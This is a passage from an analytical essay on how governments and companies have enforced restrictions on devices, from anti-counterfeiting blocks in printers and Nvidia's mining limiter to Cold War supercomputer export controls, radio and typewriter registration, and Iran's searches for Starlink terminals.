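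The rate of counterfeiting, relative to genuine cash in circulation, rose by only about a tenth while a tool once limited to trained printers reached millions of homes. *Curtailing Counterfeit Operations* (Rohde and Wadsworth, 1995) cites a Federal Reserve estimate that people passed about $70 in fake notes a year for every $1 million in circulation. The Secret Service's figures work out to about $71 for fiscal 1997 and about $78 for 2005.

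Copiers offer the best sign that a built-in restriction worked. Copier-made notes amounted to $6 million to $8 million in 1992. In 2005, counterfeiters passed $2.2 million made on copiers and laser printers, and the authorities seized another $0.8 million before anyone spent it, even though the number of machines had grown many times over. Tracing dots and note detection could each explain the fall, but so could the arrival of inkjet printers, because few counterfeiters would keep using a machine that cost thousands of dollars when a $200 one would do.

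Comparisons between countries don't isolate the effect either. The National Research Council reports 65 counterfeits per million notes for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar, although all three central banks belong to the CBCDG. Differences that large must come mostly from something other than the copiers and printers, such as the design of the notes or how carefully shopkeepers check them. The American dollar's rate in the same list is five, which is hard to reconcile with the $78 per million above and is probably a different measure.

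All these figures also depend on someone noticing the fake. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in the 1990s that nobody could determine the extent of dollar counterfeiting abroad. The system is most likely to stop someone like a teenager who puts a $20 note on the scanner, sees an error message and gives up, but nobody records those attempts.

Stopping home counterfeiters at the machine makes sense because they print a few notes when they need them and leave no stockpile for the police to find. An offset counterfeiter, by contrast, has to print a large batch to recover the cost of the equipment. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service linked 2,283 inkjet notes to 205 cases across the country, most involving only a handful of notes. In 2005 the value of fake notes passed inside the United States was about four times the value seized there, whereas abroad, where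 professionals dominated, the value seized was about four times the value passed.

Some people counterfeited money despite these restrictions. Nextgov describes a woman who pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fake notes over two years on a Hewlett-Packard printer.

### Functions that buyers do and don't miss

Almost nobody buys a printer to reproduce banknotes. A few designers and collectors have lawful reasons to do so, but everyone else can own a restricted printer for years without noticing the restriction. A manufacturer that adds the block therefore loses no customers to rivals that leave it out, which is why a voluntary arrangement among competing firms could last. Digimarc's agreement with the central banks now runs to the end of 2029.

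Music recorders and encrypted telephones were different because the restriction affected what people were paying for. People bought recorders to copy music. They bought secure telephones so that nobody else could listen, but Clipper gave the government a way to listen. Both groups had a reason to look for an unrestricted product, and ordinary computers provided one.

Central banks also had an unusual advantage in recognition because they design the notes and can include a mark for machines to detect. A counterfeiter who wants a convincing copy has to start from a marked original. Record companies could put copyright codes on a CD, but the codes generally didn't survive when the songs were converted to MP3 files.

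Nvidia's attempt to keep cryptocurrency miners away from its gaming cards was a harder case, because most customers had no interest in the restricted function but a minority could earn money from it. Miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, used graphics cards for the repeated calculations that secured its network and earned its currency in return. When Ethereum's price rose in late 2020 and early 2021, they bought cards in bulk during a chip shortage that had already made them scarce. Gamers complained that they could not get one at the list price.

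In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the pattern of Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half, while games still ran at full speed. Nvidia also announced a separate line of processors for miners, so it stood to gain commercially from separating the two markets as well as from placating gamers. In May it extended the limiter to new units of several cards more powerful than the 3060.

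Nvidia could limit mining on every new chip it made without anyone's permission, but miners had ways to avoid the limit. They could keep using the cards they already had, buy from Nvidia's rival AMD, which declined to restrict mining, or mine currencies that the limit did not recognise. Within weeks of launching the first version, Nvidia also released a test version of its driver, the software that runs the card, that accidentally lifted the restriction.

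Miners would then pay software developers for any improvement. The developers recovered much of the lost speed during 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022. Mining was legal in most countries, and a miner who restored a thousand cards to full speed roughly doubled his output from them. People try to defeat banknote blocks too, but the counterfeiting this makes possible carries a prison sentence.

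It is uncertain how much the limit helped gamers. Cards stayed scarce and expensive through 2021, and prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value and chip supplies improved. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining to secure its network. Nvidia removed the limit from its drivers the following month, about twenty months after introducing it.

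## Export limits on powerful computers, 1949 to the 2000s

An export limit restricts who may buy a machine, unlike Nvidia's limiter, which restricted what a card could do no matter who owned it. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western goods and know-how from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Working without a treaty, its members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing office.

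According to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), until the mid-1980s an American company needed the Commerce Department's explicit approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. The department did approve some sales. Under President Ford, Control Data sold some Cyber machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and other computers went to Soviet air traffic control and to a truck factory on the Kama River. The Carter and Reagan administrations tightened the policy, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cancelled several sales of high-end computers.

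### Ten machines and a handful of makers

At first the United States was the only source of the fastest computers. Japanese companies became serious competitors in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control these exports together. For the next seven years they worked from a list that named about ten models. The controls extended to any new model that exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million calculations a second on numbers with decimal points. The Commerce Department published no rules and settled the terms of each sale privately with the few manufacturers. American manufacturers came to think the department's decisions were arbitrary, and complained that Japan did not hold its own companies to the same standard.

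A licence could also impose conditions after delivery, such as limits on who could use the machine or a requirement for round-the-clock surveillance. These conditions were practical because a supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, often needed liquid cooling and special power supplies, and depended on the maker's engineers. Goodman and colleagues called these engineers the makers' "eyes and ears". An engineer servicing a machine would notice if the owner had moved or enlarged it.

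### How well the Cold War controls worked

Goodman and colleagues judged that the policy had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had covertly acquired and used a powerful Western computer.

The best-known smuggling case of the period involved a less powerful computer, the VAX 11/782, made by Digital Equipment Corporation. In November 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of one on their way to the Soviet Union. Richard Müller, a West German dealer, had obtained them through a company in South Africa. The seizure kept these parts from their buyer, but only after they had left the United States and passed through several countries. Shortly before, a KGB officer had given French intelligence documents describing a large Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology, so Müller was not the only supplier.

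The VAX case doesn't refute the study's claim, which was about the much rarer machines at the top of the market, whereas Digital sold VAX computers by the thousand. The case does suggest that the controls were weaker lower in the market. Judging by known cases also introduces a bias, since successful smuggling may never be discovered.

Soviet computers themselves provide better evidence. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful machine the Soviet Union put into series production, ran at 94 Mflops, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 could reach 160. If Soviet laboratories could have smuggled in supercomputers easily, they would have had less reason to struggle with slow domestic ones.

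Export controls explain only part of this gap. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1994 that Soviet industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, or about 30,000 transistors each. The Soviet government also forbade its computer designers to use Western components. Goodman's Russian co-authors believed their colleagues had made up for slow hardware with better mathematical methods, at least in high-priority work. If they were right, Soviet weapons designers could sometimes get the same results without the machines the controls denied them.

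Safeguards on exported computers could also encourage new suppliers outside CoCom, as they did in India. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed an American supercomputer, a Cray X-MP, under safeguards that kept the country's other scientists off it. The safeguards probably worked as intended at the bureau, but Indian institutes, frustrated by the price and the conditions, built their own machines from commercially available chips. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had a peak speed of 1,500 Mflops. Within a few years more than 30 Param systems were running in India and abroad, including in Russia.

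### From a list of names to a speed limit

Low-end computers were the first to be freed from the controls. By the mid-1980s factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and shops sold them without asking what they were for. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first group of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT, because it could no longer enforce the rule, regardless of how useful the machines might be to a foreign army.

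Listing supercomputers by name became harder as new models appeared and European firms prepared to enter the market. Congress required a published definition of a supercomputer, and in December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops), the peak speed of the Cray-1. In 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), which officials could calculate for any computer from its hardware. The United States and Japan set their supercomputer limit at 195 Mtops in 1991. Each government also got 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

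This limit soon covered machines that nobody had considered supercomputers. In February 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian workstation maker, where an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. His administration sought a limit of 2,000 Mtops, and Japan agreed to 1,500.

| Date | Limit | Sales it applied to |
|---|---|---|
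| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Supercomputers under the US-Japan arrangement |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Exports to countries such as Russia, China and India |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | The same countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | The same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | The same countries |

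The last limit is nearly a thousand times the first, although the two didn't apply to exactly the same sales. By 1998 an ordinary personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 Mtops, twice the threshold for a supercomputer seven years earlier.

### When a computer becomes too common to track

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the 1995 study to replace bargaining over the limit with a method that others could check and repeat. Goodman and colleagues began with three premises: that there are important military problems people cannot solve well without powerful computers, that hostile countries have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems, and that the computers have features that let officials control them. The first two must hold to justify a limit, and the third must hold to enforce it.

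The study's main contribution concerns the third premise. It identified six qualities that determine how controllable a machine is.

| Quality | Effect on control | Evidence from the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large machines need special rooms and are hard to move. | Newer machines fitted in a rack or on a desk. |
| Age | Owners resell old machines, and the maker loses track of them. | One maker said that customers removed half its systems within four years. |
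| Scalability | An owner can buy a small legal machine and enlarge it later. | Users could add processors to some models themselves. |
| Units in the field | A maker can follow a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. | Makers thought tracking became difficult somewhere between about 200 and several thousand. |
| Dealer network | With resellers involved, no single company sees the whole path to the user. | Cray sold directly, while Digital used dealers for all but its largest customers. |
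| Entry price | A cheaper basic version reaches many more buyers. | Below about $500,000, many universities and company departments could buy one from their own budgets. |

Several of these qualities tend to change together. When a model's entry price falls below half a million dollars, more organisations buy it, the maker takes on dealers to reach them, and a second-hand market follows. AI chips can be checked for the same qualities.

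A limit based on speed works especially poorly when buyers can add processors to a computer they already own. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge with two processors for $128,000 and with eighteen for $1.2 million. A buyer could import a small version legally and add processors as money allowed. If the maker's engineer had to do the upgrade, the maker would at least know about it, but owners of the new machines could switch off the power, insert another board and restart.

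Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model of this type became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. By then the maker would have sold many units and launched a successor, and early customers would be selling their old machines. They based the two-year figure on judgement rather than measurement. They noted that workstation makers often made 70% to 90% of a model's lifetime sales in the first two years, so control might fail after only one year.

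They also acknowledged that there is no sharp line between controllable and uncontrollable machines, because manufacturers, officials and users were unlikely to agree on a tolerable cost.

### Finding a limit between supply and need

The method required a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound was the performance that a restricted country could obtain despite the rule, either by buying a Western computer that could not be controlled or by building its own. A limit below that would burden sellers without denying the country anything. The upper bound was set by the least demanding military use that needed more performance than the lower bound, because a higher limit would release computers for that use.

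For the lower bound, the study compared Western machines with those built in Russia, China and India. The Western machines had pulled ahead within a few years because workstation makers had begun putting many processors in a single computer. The most powerful uncontrollable models in mid-1995 were the Silicon Graphics Challenge and the Cray CS6400, which put the lower bound between 4,000 and 5,000 Mtops. The study projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

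For the upper bound, they used Defense Department records and interviewed some of the engineers who ran the programs. They asked for the smallest computer that could do each job. This differed from the computer the engineers had, and even more from the one they wanted. In weather forecasting, a basic capability required much less computing power than a useful one. A workstation of about 200 Mtops could run a global model at a resolution of 120 kilometres, but the armed forces needed more than 10,000 Mtops for the 45-kilometre forecasts that military planners wanted.

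The study found one group of research and design uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of military operations starting at about 10,000. In mid-1995 the government could therefore usefully set the limit between roughly 4,200 and 7,000. A limit near the bottom of that range would cover every computer that officials could still control, but would be obsolete within a year or two. One near 7,000 would last longer and free computers for very few additional military uses. A limit above 7,000 would start to release computers suitable for work on submarine-detecting sensors and radar imaging, and one above 10,000 would also release those suitable for military weather prediction.

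Even the better choice would not last long. The authors forecast that the lower bound would be about 7,600 Mtops in 1997, above the first group of military uses, so they called for a review at least once a year.

Export limits, however strict, could no longer prevent many uses of computers. Many of the roughly 600 research and testing programs in the study needed less than 1,000 Mtops. According to the study, computer controls could do little to stop a country from designing its first nuclear weapon, though they might slow work on more advanced ones. Limits could no longer prevent code-breaking either, because the work suited groups of ordinary machines.

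Military capability did not always depend on computer speed. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces ran most of their communications network on workstations rated at about 21 and 53 Mtops. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but worked well by the time the ground attack began in February, because engineers had improved the software without replacing any hardware. A limit in Mtops could not have kept anyone from gaining the same capability through better software.

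### The auditors' objections

In January 1996 the Clinton administration adopted a system based largely on the study. It sorted countries into four groups, from close allies that needed no licence to embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. In the group that included Russia and China, exporters could sell civilian buyers computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they had. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997.

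In 1997 several American exporters shipped powerful computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military customer, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). One laboratory received 17 machines. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to examine the basis for the new limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found two main faults in the 1995 study. The study offered no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and never estimated what controlling them would cost. GAO considered the study's tracking limit of anywhere from 200 to several thousand units too vague to settle whether such computers could be controlled. The study also examined how the American military used powerful computers but did not assess what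 countries such as China could do with them, which was part of its task.

The auditors also criticised the administration. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 Mtops when their main source had concluded that exports of computers below 4,000 Mtops could not be controlled. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to.

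The researchers replied that they had not analysed the threat because the government lacked the data for it, according to a press story that Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list. Goodman, the study's lead author, also disputed GAO's criticism of its analysis. The researchers did include in the study a brief table of selected countries' ability to use such computers, and they asked the government to collect better information. The project took about three months.

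The Commerce Department offered a different defence. In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Under Secretary William Reinsch said companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 Mtops and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, but only hundreds above that. Buyers could also order second-hand machines from overseas over the internet, and many friendly governments did not enforce American rules on resale.

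GAO and Reinsch were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether Russia or China could get equivalent computers from a foreign manufacturer, and found that they mostly could not, because American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and the few Japanese and European competitors faced export controls of their own. Reinsch was worried about American machines already sold in Europe or Asia, which could be diverted to a country even if it had no alternative supplier.

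Export records analysed by GAO supply some of the evidence missing from the study. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,638 computers rated from 2,000 to just under 7,000 Mtops, and 329 rated at 7,000 or more. The makers estimated that a few hundred machines might be manageable, but that several thousand spread over dozens of countries would be much harder to manage. The comparison is rough because those estimates referred to a single company's customers, but it still favours a limit near 7,000 Mtops over one at 2,000.

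The companies' paperwork also supports the study's concern about dealers. One exporter reported only one reseller although it used several, and admitted that its foreign customers resold computers to users it did not know. Another listed the purpose of several sales only as "resale". A third did better by requiring its resellers to obtain a statement from each final user, so some of the loss of control came from poor record-keeping rather than from the machines themselves.

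The sales to the Russian laboratories are weaker evidence that computer exports could not be controlled. The exporters shipped the computers without licences, so officials had not reviewed the sales, and a review might have stopped them. Congress therefore required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to this group of countries, which gave officials ten days to object. It also required an on-site check of each of these computers after delivery.

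Officials soon fell behind with the visits. By the time of GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, they had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998, or about 27%. All the checks were favourable, but inspectors could confirm a computer's location far more easily than its use. China had refused all such visits until June 1998.

In June 1998 the Energy Department reported that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. It thought India and Pakistan might benefit from machines of between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops, because their tests that May had given them data to work with. But the study had already placed machines of that power below the level that officials could control. The 77 computers that American firms exported to China in 1996 and 1997 averaged only about 3,100 Mtops.

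In a second paper in 1998, the Stanford authors suggested that officials could recover some control by judging each computer by the largest configuration it could reach, instead of by its size when it left the factory. The rule would have covered buyers who started with a small machine and added processors. GAO read the proposal as an admission that better rules could make some supposedly uncontrollable machines controllable again. However, the proposal did not address buyers who connected several separate computers.

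### Supercomputers from ordinary processors

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. Its processors, network equipment and software could all be bought openly, and a leading program for coordinating the machines was free on the internet. Goodman and colleagues had no doubt that most clusters were uncontrollable, but they left clusters out of the lower bound because a cluster was often a poor substitute for a supercomputer with the same rating.

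Clusters were slow at moving data between processors, because their networks had between a tenth and a hundredth of the performance of the connections inside a supercomputer. This hardly mattered when a problem split into independent parts, as in code-breaking or drawing the frames of a film. But in a weather model, each patch of sky depends on its neighbours, so processors must keep exchanging results. In one experiment, researchers ran such a model on up to 16 IBM workstations. Together the workstations were rated at about 640 Mtops, more than the 500 of a single-processor Cray Y-MP, but they took four times as long as the Cray. Adding machines beyond the eighth brought little improvement.

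Faster networks could narrow the gap. A simulation of another program, which traced chemicals in the air over Los Angeles, predicted that 256 workstations would beat a 16-processor Cray C90 if they had a fast network and more efficient software. Even with 1995 equipment, the study estimated that clusters could do about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing work it examined, at some level of adequacy.

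Supercomputer makers had meanwhile begun to use the same processors. Designing a leading processor and building its factory cost billions of dollars, which only the personal computer and workstation markets could repay. Cray built its T3D around Digital's Alpha chip, and IBM's SP2 used the chips from IBM's workstations. Supercomputers still differed from other computers in the connections between their processors and the software that managed them. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1994 that the hardest part of Intel's parallel machines to obtain was a custom chip that routed messages, and that the hardware was almost useless without software on which Intel had spent hundreds of person-years.

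Both advantages faded. In 1994 researchers working for NASA connected 16 ordinary Intel processors into a cluster they called Beowulf, and published the design. Universities and laboratories copied it, companies began selling fast networks to anyone, and programmers rewrote their software to run on clusters. By late 2004 clusters made up more than half of the world's 500 fastest computers.

American companies still dominated processor design, so the manufacturing chokepoint remained. Using it would have required licensing a part that went into millions of office computers. Chip makers could not tell which of those computers would end up in a weapons laboratory, just as makers of blank discs could not tell what their buyers would copy. Processors were also easy to smuggle, since one person could carry hundreds in a suitcase.

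The government responded mainly by raising the limits. GAO criticised the administration in 1998 for relaxing them without evidence, but in December 2000 it concluded that controls on individual machines had become ineffective because countries could link smaller ones. In 2003 Virginia Tech, an American university, spent about $5 million linking 1,100 Apple desktop computers into the third-fastest computer in the world. In 2007 a research centre in Tehran announced that it had built a supercomputer with 216 processor cores from AMD, an American company that could not lawfully sell to Iran.

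## Registering, searching and remotely checking devices in use

If a state can't control the sale of a device, as the United States couldn't with ordinary processors, it can still require owners to register the device, it can search their homes for it, or it can use software inside the device to check how they use it. Whichever method it chooses, it has to influence millions of people, most of whom will never meet an inspector.

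### What it takes to deter an owner

An owner who thinks only about money will obey a rule when the expected penalty is greater than what he gains by breaking it:

**inspection rate × chance of detection × penalty > benefit**

The inspection rate is the share of devices that officials examine in a year, and the chance of detection is the share of violations on those devices that they find. Suppose people own 10 million devices. Officials inspect 5% of them each year, at $20 per device, and find half of the violations on the devices they inspect. The inspections cost $10 million a year. A violator has a 2.5% chance of getting caught in any year, so if he gains $50 a year from the forbidden use, the penalty must exceed $2,000 to deter him.

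| Share of devices inspected each year | Yearly cost of inspections | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $2,000 |
| 25% | $50 million | $400 |
| 100% | $200 million | $100 |

These costs exclude the courts and the work of collecting fines. If a tenth of owners break the rule, inspectors in the 5% case will catch 25,000 people a year, all of whom have to be made to pay. Deterrence also depends on what people actually pay. If inspectors accept a $200 bribe to ignore a violation, the expected cost of breaking the rule falls from $50 a year to $5.

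Informers help because they tell officials whom to inspect. If neighbours' tips raise violators' yearly chance of an inspection from 5% to 25%, a penalty of just over $400 is enough to deter them, and officials need not do more inspections overall. Real owners don't calculate this carefully. Some fear a small chance of prison far more than the formula implies, and others value the forbidden use at much more than $50.

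Software can check every device all the time, at very little cost per device once it is installed. If it also blocks the forbidden use, the owner gains nothing by trying, and the state needs penalties only for people who tamper with the software.

### Typewriters in Romania and radios in the occupied Netherlands

A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* says its stated purpose was to stop anti-communist leaflets. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine hostile to the government, wrote that the police "fingerprinted" each machine, presumably by taking a sample of its type, and issued permits to "loyal citizens". According to an account from the period that Far Outliers (2022) reproduces, owners had to bring the machine back every year to show that nobody had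 altered the keys. Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) recalls that owners also had to explain why they needed a typewriter, and that shops did not sell them. With the samples on file, the police could trace a leaflet to a registered machine without searching anyone's home, but they had to rely on informers if the machine was unregistered. The same account says virtually every workplace had spies and a secret policeman with his own desk. Nobody seems to have published how many owners complied, so the registry's effect on leaflets is unknown.

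The German occupiers of the Netherlands banned radio sales in December 1941. On 13 May 1943 they ordered the Dutch to hand in their sets, to stop them listening to Radio Oranje, a Dutch programme broadcast from London. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte* puts the number of sets at 1.2 million and the number confiscated at 840,000, or 70%. The Dutch history site tweedewereldoorlog.nl says about 800,000 were confiscated. Anyone who kept a radio risked a heavy fine or even death, according to Crypto Museum, yet people often handed in one set and kept another. Employees of the radio makers Philips and NSF secretly built receivers small enough to hide in a cigar box. Most owners did give up their radios. In August the Wanganui Chronicle's *Nazi Police Raids* (1943) took the many arrests for hidden radios and hidden men as a sign that the Dutch were practically ignoring German orders, but as far as radios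 went, this was wartime propaganda. Still, about 360,000 sets remained, and one hidden radio could supply the news for a whole underground newspaper.

### American radio users who ignored their licences

American officials could not threaten anything so severe when citizens' band (CB) radio users began ignoring the rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had opened this cheap, short-range voice service in 1958 for business and necessary personal messages. GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) reports that licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975. The FCC estimated that these covered almost 6 million transmitters. Applicants did not have to show that they needed a radio, and an examiner spent about two minutes on each form.

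Many people used CB radios without applying for a licence. When the FCC inspected trucks with the radios, nearly 57% of the operators had none. Drivers used the radios to warn one another of police radar and open weighing stations. Of the 45 states that answered GAO's questionnaire, 42 reported that people used CB to break the law or avoid the police.

FCC engineers could easily hear offences but could seldom tell who was committing them. Users were supposed to announce a call sign, but many went by names such as "Silver Fox" and "Mule Skinner". Failing to give a call sign was the most common offence, accounting for about a quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in fiscal 1974. To find a user, engineers drove around with direction-finding equipment, and GAO saw them take up to 60 minutes to locate one violator. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams but could afford only four. Each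 team spent several evenings in a city before moving on, and violations soon resumed.

The fines were too rare and too small to make up for this. In fiscal 1974 the FCC imposed 1,159 fines averaging $228, but it routinely reduced them, and violators made only 696 payments averaging $79. The fines imposed came to 24 cents for each of the 1.1 million licences in force at the end of 1974, and the money collected came to five cents. A licence cost $20 for five years, or $4 a year. Federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue violators who refused to pay such small sums.

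The FCC could fine only licence holders, so taking out a licence exposed users to fines they could otherwise escape. Unlicensed users usually got a warning letter, because the only alternative was criminal prosecution, which the FCC thought too harsh for most cases.

In 1975 the FCC stopped routinely reducing fines and cut the price of a five-year licence to $4, hoping more people would buy one. It also removed idle conversation from the list of forbidden uses and largely stopped listening for it, because there were millions of transmitters. GAO called this a reasonable use of limited staff.

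The FCC also considered making manufacturers build an automatic identification signal into every new transmitter. The signal would have saved the engineers much of their searching, but it could not be added to existing sets, and many of their makers had gone out of business. The FCC expected most transmitters to have the signal only after six to eight years, a usual delay when a rule covers only new units. Someone would also have had to record each resale, and some users would have altered their sets to defeat the system. The FCC never required the signal for CB.

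Congress eventually let the FCC drop individual licences for Citizens Band (CB) radio. Mayer (1982), in *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement*, reported that officials would do so as soon as President Reagan signed the bill, and the requirement ended in 1983. The rules in the FCC's *Citizens Band (CB) Radio Service*, which mostly date from June 1983, describe CB as a service for the "personal or business activities of the general public", which is how millions of people had already been using it.

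The FCC kept its rules on equipment. For less than $85, a user could buy an amplifier that boosted a CB transmitter to about ten times its legal power, enough to disrupt the neighbours' television. In January 1975 the FCC banned the sale, import and use of amplifiers that worked on CB frequencies. In 1978 it also banned the manufacture of any amplifier that could operate between 24 and 35 megahertz, a range that includes the CB channels. Companies could not evade this ban by advertising their amplifiers to amateur radio operators, who could lawfully use higher power. But amateurs could no longer buy a ready-made amplifier for one of their own bands, which also fell within the range.

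It is unclear how much the manufacturing ban reduced interference, because people could keep the amplifiers they had or build their own. Decades later ARRL, the national association of American amateur radio operators, was still complaining about altered CB sets and imported ones that could transmit outside the CB channels. But the FCC could enforce the ban against companies with known addresses, without sending an engineer to look for each buyer.

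### Satellite dishes and Starlink in Iran

Iran's parliament moved to ban satellite television dishes in 1994, and the law took effect the following year. A dish has to face the sky, so inspectors can often spot one from the street or a neighbouring roof. In 2016, the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that about 70% of Iranians were breaking the law by using satellite television. That summer the Basij, a volunteer militia, destroyed 100,000 dishes and receivers in a public ceremony in Tehran. Even if it had seized them all in a single year, they were well under 1% of the dishes that Jannati's figure implies. At that rate, the maximum fine of about $2,800 would have averaged less than $28 a year per dish owner. Dishes were easy to find, but this was of little use because so many people owned them and police would have had to return every time a family replaced one.

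Terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, are small dishes that transmit as well as receive, so police can look for their radio signals. They are also much rarer than television dishes. Activists have smuggled them into Iran since 2022, helped by an American exemption from sanctions. Digital activists put the number there at about 50,000, according to a New York Times report cited by Lawfare. The Week's *Why is Iran jamming, seizing Starlink terminals amid protests?* (2026) gives the same figure. It is uncertain because smuggled terminals can't be counted exactly and activists may want the network to seem large.

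Iran outlawed the terminals in 2025, after its June war with Israel. Users can face up to two years in prison, according to Samaa TV, and The Jerusalem Post reports that a court can impose the death penalty if it treats the activity as espionage. Security agencies search for the terminals with drones and with trucks that trace their signals.

The Iranian authorities have also jammed Starlink. Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity specialist at a human rights group who was in touch with users in Iran, told Ruwitch (2026) that the jamming seemed to go "neighborhood by neighborhood" and that the authorities did not have the technology to stop Starlink. A jammer has to be near the terminals it affects, so it is hard to cover a large country. Rashidi supports the users, but Iran's own diplomats also told a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications,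 in November 2025 that their country was struggling to find and disable the terminals.

The seizures reported in the first months of 2026 were small compared with the estimated total.

| Reported by | Seizures | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| heise online's *Iranian authorities confiscate Starlink terminals and arrest sellers* | 139 terminals, with 46 arrests | A semi-official Iranian news agency |
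| The Morning's *Iran says it seized hundreds of Starlink terminals, state media reports* (2026) | Hundreds of terminals nationwide by 17 March | Iran's intelligence ministry |
| HRANA's *3,121 Prosecuted, 2,406 Held Under Iran's Espionage Law* | 40 terminals in one county of Tehran province since 21 March | A local Basij commander |

Some of these counts may overlap. Even if the authorities seized 1,000 terminals a year, a user's chance of losing one in that year would be about 2%. A 2% risk of a two-year sentence averages out to about 15 days in prison for each year of use, not counting the much smaller risk of execution. That would deter most people in normal times. But the government shut down most internet access during protests in January 2026 and again after American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, so a terminal could be a family's only link to the outside world. The National's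 *Smuggling ring funnels Starlink into blacked-out Iran, report says* (2026) describes a network that was still smuggling terminals into Iran that spring.

Most Iranians still had no way around the shutdown. If 20 people shared each of the 50,000 terminals, a million could get online, or about 1% of the population. The government kept the rest offline mainly by controlling domestic internet providers, which it could order to disconnect their customers. Searching for terminals only limited how many people could get around the shutdown.

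SpaceX can remotely turn off any terminal after it is sold, a power Iran lacks. In 2025, Iran asked the International Telecommunication Union to make the United States and Norway, where Starlink is registered, block the service. SpaceX instead waived its subscription fee for users in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists* (2026).

### North Korean radios before the phones

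Legal radios in North Korea have dials fixed to state stations. Anyone who wants to hear a foreign broadcast must modify the set or buy an illegal one that tunes freely. For decades the state relied on informers and home inspections to enforce this restriction, but the famine of the mid-1990s left it unable to support its security officers, and many of them began taking bribes.

Kretchun and Kim's *A Quiet Opening* reports on a 2010 survey of 250 North Korean refugees and travellers by the research company InterMedia. Of them, 27% had listened to foreign radio in North Korea. Of the 86 radio listeners who described their sets, 77% had one that could be tuned freely, although many of them also had one with fixed tuning. Most of the free-tuning sets came from markets or Chinese merchants. The survey drew heavily on people from provinces near China, who could get foreign goods more easily, so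 the figures are probably too high for the country as a whole.

Discs spread faster than radios in North Korea. The share of InterMedia's respondents who had watched foreign DVDs there rose from 20% in 2008 to 48% in 2010. DVD players were legal because they could also play approved films, so inspectors had to find the disc itself. Kretchun and Kim considered the ban on foreign films nearly impossible to enforce. A 25-year-old man described watching a South Korean drama with the door locked, the curtains closed and an earphone in, ready to move if inspectors came.

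Mobile phones first arrived in North Korea in late 2002. Within two years the government had banned them and confiscated the registered ones without compensation, according to *Cell Phones* (2014) by 38 North, a research group on North Korea. In 2008 the government opened a new network with the Egyptian company Orascom. The phones could not make international calls or reach the internet, but they could play files, and people soon used them to share South Korean dramas, pop songs and novels.

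### A phone that deletes foreign films

Between 2012 and 2014 the government pushed owners to install an update that stopped most of this. *Project Reveal*, by Williams and Schiess, describes how the software works, based on their study of a North Korean phone and tablet and on earlier analyses. Every file must carry a digital signature, a code that the phone can check but nobody can forge without a secret key. The government signs approved apps and media with its key. The phone signs its owner's photographs and recordings with a signature tied to the phone's serial number.

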